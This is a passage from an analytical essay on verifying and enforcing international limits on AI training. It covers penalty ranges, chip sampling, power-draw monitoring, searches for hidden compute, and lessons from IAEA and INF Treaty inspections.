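G / (p − p₀) ≤ F ≤ M / p₀.

Below this range members cheat, and above it honest countries don't join.

A model posted on an online forum in August 2026 gives values for both limits on the penalty. It concerns developers that join an international scheme, but the arithmetic is the same for countries. The gain from cheating is 0.45 (the units could be billions of euros): 0.35 from the violation itself plus 0.20 in saved compliance costs, minus 0.10 spent on hiding it. Membership is worth 0.48 before compliance costs and 0.28 after them. Cheats face a 50% chance of the penalty, and honest members a 6% chance. The lower limit is therefore 0.45/(0.50 − 0.06), or about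 1.02, and the upper limit is 0.28/0.06, or about 4.67. The inputs are illustrative, and the author has no formal training in game theory, but the calculation is correct.

The table keeps everything else the same and varies the probability of a wrongful sanction.

| Probability of a wrongful sanction | Smallest penalty that deters cheating | Largest penalty that honest members accept |
|---|---|---|
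| 2% | 0.94 | 14.0 |
| 6% | 1.02 | 4.67 |
| 10% | 1.13 | 2.80 |
| 15% | 1.29 | 1.87 |
| 19.2% | 1.46 | 1.46 |
| 25% | 1.80 | 1.12 |

At 19.2% only one penalty works, and above that none does. Any penalty large enough to stop cheating then keeps honest countries out.

A workable penalty exists only if the detection rate, p, is at least 1 + G/M times the rate of false findings, p₀, or about 2.6 times in this example. If sanctions follow only from inspections, more inspections can't raise this ratio. Doubling their number doubles both p and p₀, which halves the upper and lower limits on the penalty but still leaves no penalty that works. Requiring a second inspection before any sanction can raise the ratio. Suppose 20% of honest members face a wrongful sanction, so no penalty works. If a second team confirms 80% of the correct findings but only 20% of the false ones, p falls to 40% and p₀ to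 4%, and any penalty from 1.25 to 7 works.

In the forum model, the value of membership also rises in proportion to the share of the world's frontier AI capacity that the agreement covers. The figures above assume a share of 60%. Honest members do better outside the agreement unless it covers at least 36% of capacity when the penalty is 1.46, or at least 55% when the penalty is 4. A new agreement might therefore start with modest penalties and raise them as its coverage grows.

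### Penalties without a court

Expulsion alone is too weak to deter cheating in this example. An expelled state loses at most 0.48, the value of membership before compliance costs, which is less than half the loss of 1.02 needed for deterrence. The other members have to add a penalty from outside the agreement, and for AI the obvious choice is restricting access to chips.

A handful of companies control the supply of advanced chips. TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, and ASML alone makes the machines that print their finest circuits (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026, *How to Catch a GPU*). Governments are already cooperating to control AI technology. In November 2026, the United States, Britain, Japan and seven other countries signed a declaration that aims to combat its unauthorised transfer or misuse (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI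 technology*).

Members could also refuse to sell chips to countries that never join. If a country then loses L by staying out, the upper limit on the penalty rises to (M + L)/p₀. An L of 0.5 would raise the limit from 4.67 to 13. But the threat works only on countries that can't make their own chips, and it gives those countries a strong reason to learn how to make them.

Unlike a fine, an embargo also hurts the seller, which loses sales. After a violation, the seller may prefer to accept a promise of better behaviour and keep trading. A government that expects this has less reason to comply. The problem resembles that of a regulator that cancels audits to save money, except that no legislature can bind the governments involved.

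A threat to end one's own restraint is more believable, because a government that no longer trusts its rival will want to resume its own programme anyway. It is also dangerous, because if the agreement exists to prevent risky training, carrying out the threat would lead to more of that training.

### Sampling the world's chips

Most proposals for checking limits on AI training rely on counting chips, because the largest training runs need thousands of them. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) introduced the idea of sampling these chips. Each chip's built-in software would save a snapshot of the model's weights at random moments and record a fingerprint of it. The chip's owner would keep training records showing which run produced the snapshot. Governments would track chips from the factory onwards to prevent secret stockpiles.

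Inspectors would then pick chips at random, read the fingerprints, look for tampering and ask the owner to account for what they found. Owners who didn't want foreigners in their data centres could send the chips to a neutral site. A forbidden run would leave evidence on nearly every chip that took part for a month, so inspectors would need to find only one.

Shavit imagines a world with 10 million chips, each three times as fast as Nvidia's H100. A run of about 10²⁵ operations that finished in a month would use about 1,270 of them, or one in 7,900. By the same formula that auditors use for rare records, inspectors would have to examine about 19,000 chips a month for a 90% chance of finding one of those used in the run. If each inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, the 232,000 checks needed annually would take about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy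 Agency (IAEA) had in 2021.

Larger runs are much easier to catch. The table gives the figures for 10 million ordinary H100s and the same 90% chance.

| Training run | Operations | Chips to inspect each year |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3.1 × 10²³ | 2.4 million |
| PaLM (2022) | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | 299,000 |
| Projected larger model | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 6,020 |
| Projected very large model | 1.3 × 10²⁸ | 58 |

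The world now has about 20.2 million frontier AI chips, according to figures from the research group Epoch AI that Koopmanschap and Barten cite. Under Shavit's other assumptions, this would double the number of inspectors needed to about 470, which would still be a small agency.

The guarantee covers only runs at least twice the permitted size, because a snapshot taken before a run reaches the limit does not show a violation. Inspectors could take up to 30 days after a run ends to catch it, and the owner could copy the finished model in that time. Many chips already sold in 2023 lacked the necessary security features, and the system would have to exempt chips used for other work, such as climate modelling.

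Researchers have since tested ways to monitor chips from the outside, without relying on the chip's own software. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia chip and recorded the current during permitted activity (running a finished model or sitting idle). A detector fitted only to these recordings caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted activity.

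One false alarm every 8.8 hours is about 1,000 a year for a single chip, and about 11,000 an hour for a data centre with 100,000 chips. A single false alarm is too little evidence to estimate the rate precisely, but sanctions could not follow from alarms like these without further checks.

A dishonest owner could also spoil the reference recording. In one test, Kimpson added a minute and a half of training to the 28 minutes of permitted work used to set the alarm threshold. The detector then missed every sample of one kind of hidden training and gave no sign that anything was wrong.

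A meter for a whole data centre would avoid some of the multiplication. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports that such a meter can detect training hidden among declared work. The best evasion the researchers found escaped detection in about one run in seven after a day, but it needed 93% more computing to train an equally good model. Inspections therefore deter violations through both the risk of discovery and the extra computing that hiding requires. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device, still only a schematic design, that would record a fingerprint of all data entering and leaving a data centre, so that the owner could later show that it matched the declared work.

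The most demanding draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would put every declared chip cluster under continuous on-site verification. If inspectors couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

### Looking for chips that nobody declared

These checks cover only chips that inspectors know about. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that hidden chips are the problem most likely to defeat an agreement. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

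Satellites can find large sites by their cooling equipment. This claim rests on one analysis, in which a classifier found every data centre that drew more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but missed all four smaller ones. If a government actively hides its sites, even clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 chips may escape notice. A hidden cluster of 10,000 chips could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations, California's threshold for a frontier model, in about five months.

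A cheat could also spread a training run across many small sites. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates how many inspections it would take to find one such site in the United States. A site with 16 chips uses about 26 kilowatts around the clock, as much as 20 homes, so it would stand out on an ordinary electricity meter. The operator would have to hide this power use within that of a larger business, and about 235,000 American sites use enough power for that.

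A run of 10²⁶ operations would need about 131 such sites to finish within two years. If inspectors visited 2,649 of the 235,000 candidates at random each year, they would have a 95% chance of finding at least one in that time. A run of 10²⁵ would need only 13 sites, so inspectors would need to make 24,112 visits a year for the same chance. The American workplace safety agency makes about 30,000 visits a year. These figures assume that a visit always reveals the chips. If inspectors missed the chips half the time, they would need about twice as many visits.

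Parshall also adapts the deterrence condition. A country caught halfway through a secret run loses the model as well as paying the penalty, so cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection, p, reaches G/(G + F), where G is the gain from cheating and F is the penalty. This threshold is lower than G/F. For a gain of 0.45 and a penalty of 1, it is 31% instead of 45%. But if a government thinks a secret model is worth nine times any penalty, the threshold is still 90%.

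Parshall's calculation is for a country that trusts its own electricity data. A rival power would have to trust the other side's, and persuade it to accept thousands of random visits. History is not encouraging about that. In the 1963 talks on banning nuclear tests, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven, as Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recounts. They never closed the gap, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspections. Seven random visits a year would have less than a 1% chance of finding any of Parshall's 131 sites in two years. (The 1963 inspections would have followed up suspicious tremors, so they needed far fewer.)

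Governments resist inspection visits partly because inspectors see more than they need to check compliance. Daley argues that access that reassures one side exposes the other's secrets, and that better AI makes this worse by letting inspectors infer more from what they see. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests limiting visits to randomly chosen chips or racks, where inspectors would check only whether anyone had tampered with the remote monitoring.

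### What nuclear inspectors count

The IAEA measures nuclear material in "significant quantities". One significant quantity is roughly what a country needs for one bomb, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium. FDD (2017) describes two goals that guide IAEA inspections. The quantity goal is to establish that no significant quantity has gone missing over a set period, usually a year. The timeliness goal is to detect a sudden diversion soon enough to act.

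How quickly inspectors aim to detect diverted nuclear material depends on its *conversion time*, which the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* gives as the time needed to turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb. The goal is to detect diversion within about a month for separated plutonium and a year for low-enriched uranium. Inspectors rely on random samples, typically large enough to give a 90% chance of detection where the material is most sensitive and a lower chance elsewhere.

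A violation of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty goes to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can veto a response. Even when inspectors detect a problem and the Council imposes a penalty, the penalty may not work. Inspectors found discrepancies in North Korea's declarations in 1992, and the country announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The Council then imposed sanctions, but North Korea kept its weapons.

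Inspectors had a simpler task under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles within a certain range, 846 American and 1,846 Soviet ones, according to Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*. Inspectors could count the declared missiles and watch their destruction instead of sampling them. Each side also used its satellites to look for hidden missiles. The treaty set no numerical target for the chance of detection.

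Each side also stationed up to 30 inspectors outside one of the other's factories to check departing vehicles and catch any new production at once (FAS). The Soviet factory at Votkinsk had made the banned SS-20 and still made the permitted SS-25, which looked much like it (National Academies' *A Status Report on INF Inspections*). Inspectors told the two apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), similar checks at the gates of data centres are feasible within two years.

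Inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty ended in 2001, although its ban continued, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*. From at least 2013 the United States accused Russia of breaking the treaty. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* describes fruitless talks and American plans for new missiles, meant partly to push Russia towards a settlement. Russia complained that American launchers in Romania could hold banned missiles, and The Moscow Times (2018) carried a proposal that each side open the disputed equipment to the other's experts. The United States withdrew in 2019. The only serious penalty for Russia was that the United States stopped limiting its own missiles, which also ended the treaty.

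### Where the comparison with AI fails

The IAEA's full nuclear inspections apply mainly to countries that have renounced nuclear weapons, but an AI agreement would have to start with the countries that lead in AI. These include the United States and China, which are among the five recognised nuclear powers. In those five countries, the IAEA's conclusions apply only to selected facilities, as Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* explains.

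*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements against objective standards, and that AI has no comparable test for dangerous systems. The same chips can train a permitted model one week and a forbidden one the next. A country required to delete a forbidden model may also keep a copy, whereas a destroyed missile is gone for good.

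The INF Treaty left both sides with other nuclear weapons and roughly equal strength. Daley points out that an AI race may offer no such balance. If a small lead could become permanent, the leading country would lose its advantage by letting others monitor it. M could therefore be negative for that country, whose membership matters most. If so, the upper limit on F is below zero, and no penalty can make joining worthwhile for it.

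Finally, the computing needed for a given AI ability keeps falling, whereas the amount of plutonium in a bomb changes little. If methods keep becoming three times as efficient each year, the rate Parshall uses, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 10²⁵ in about two years. The number of inspections needed to find it would then rise from 2,649 to 24,112 a year, even with no new chips.
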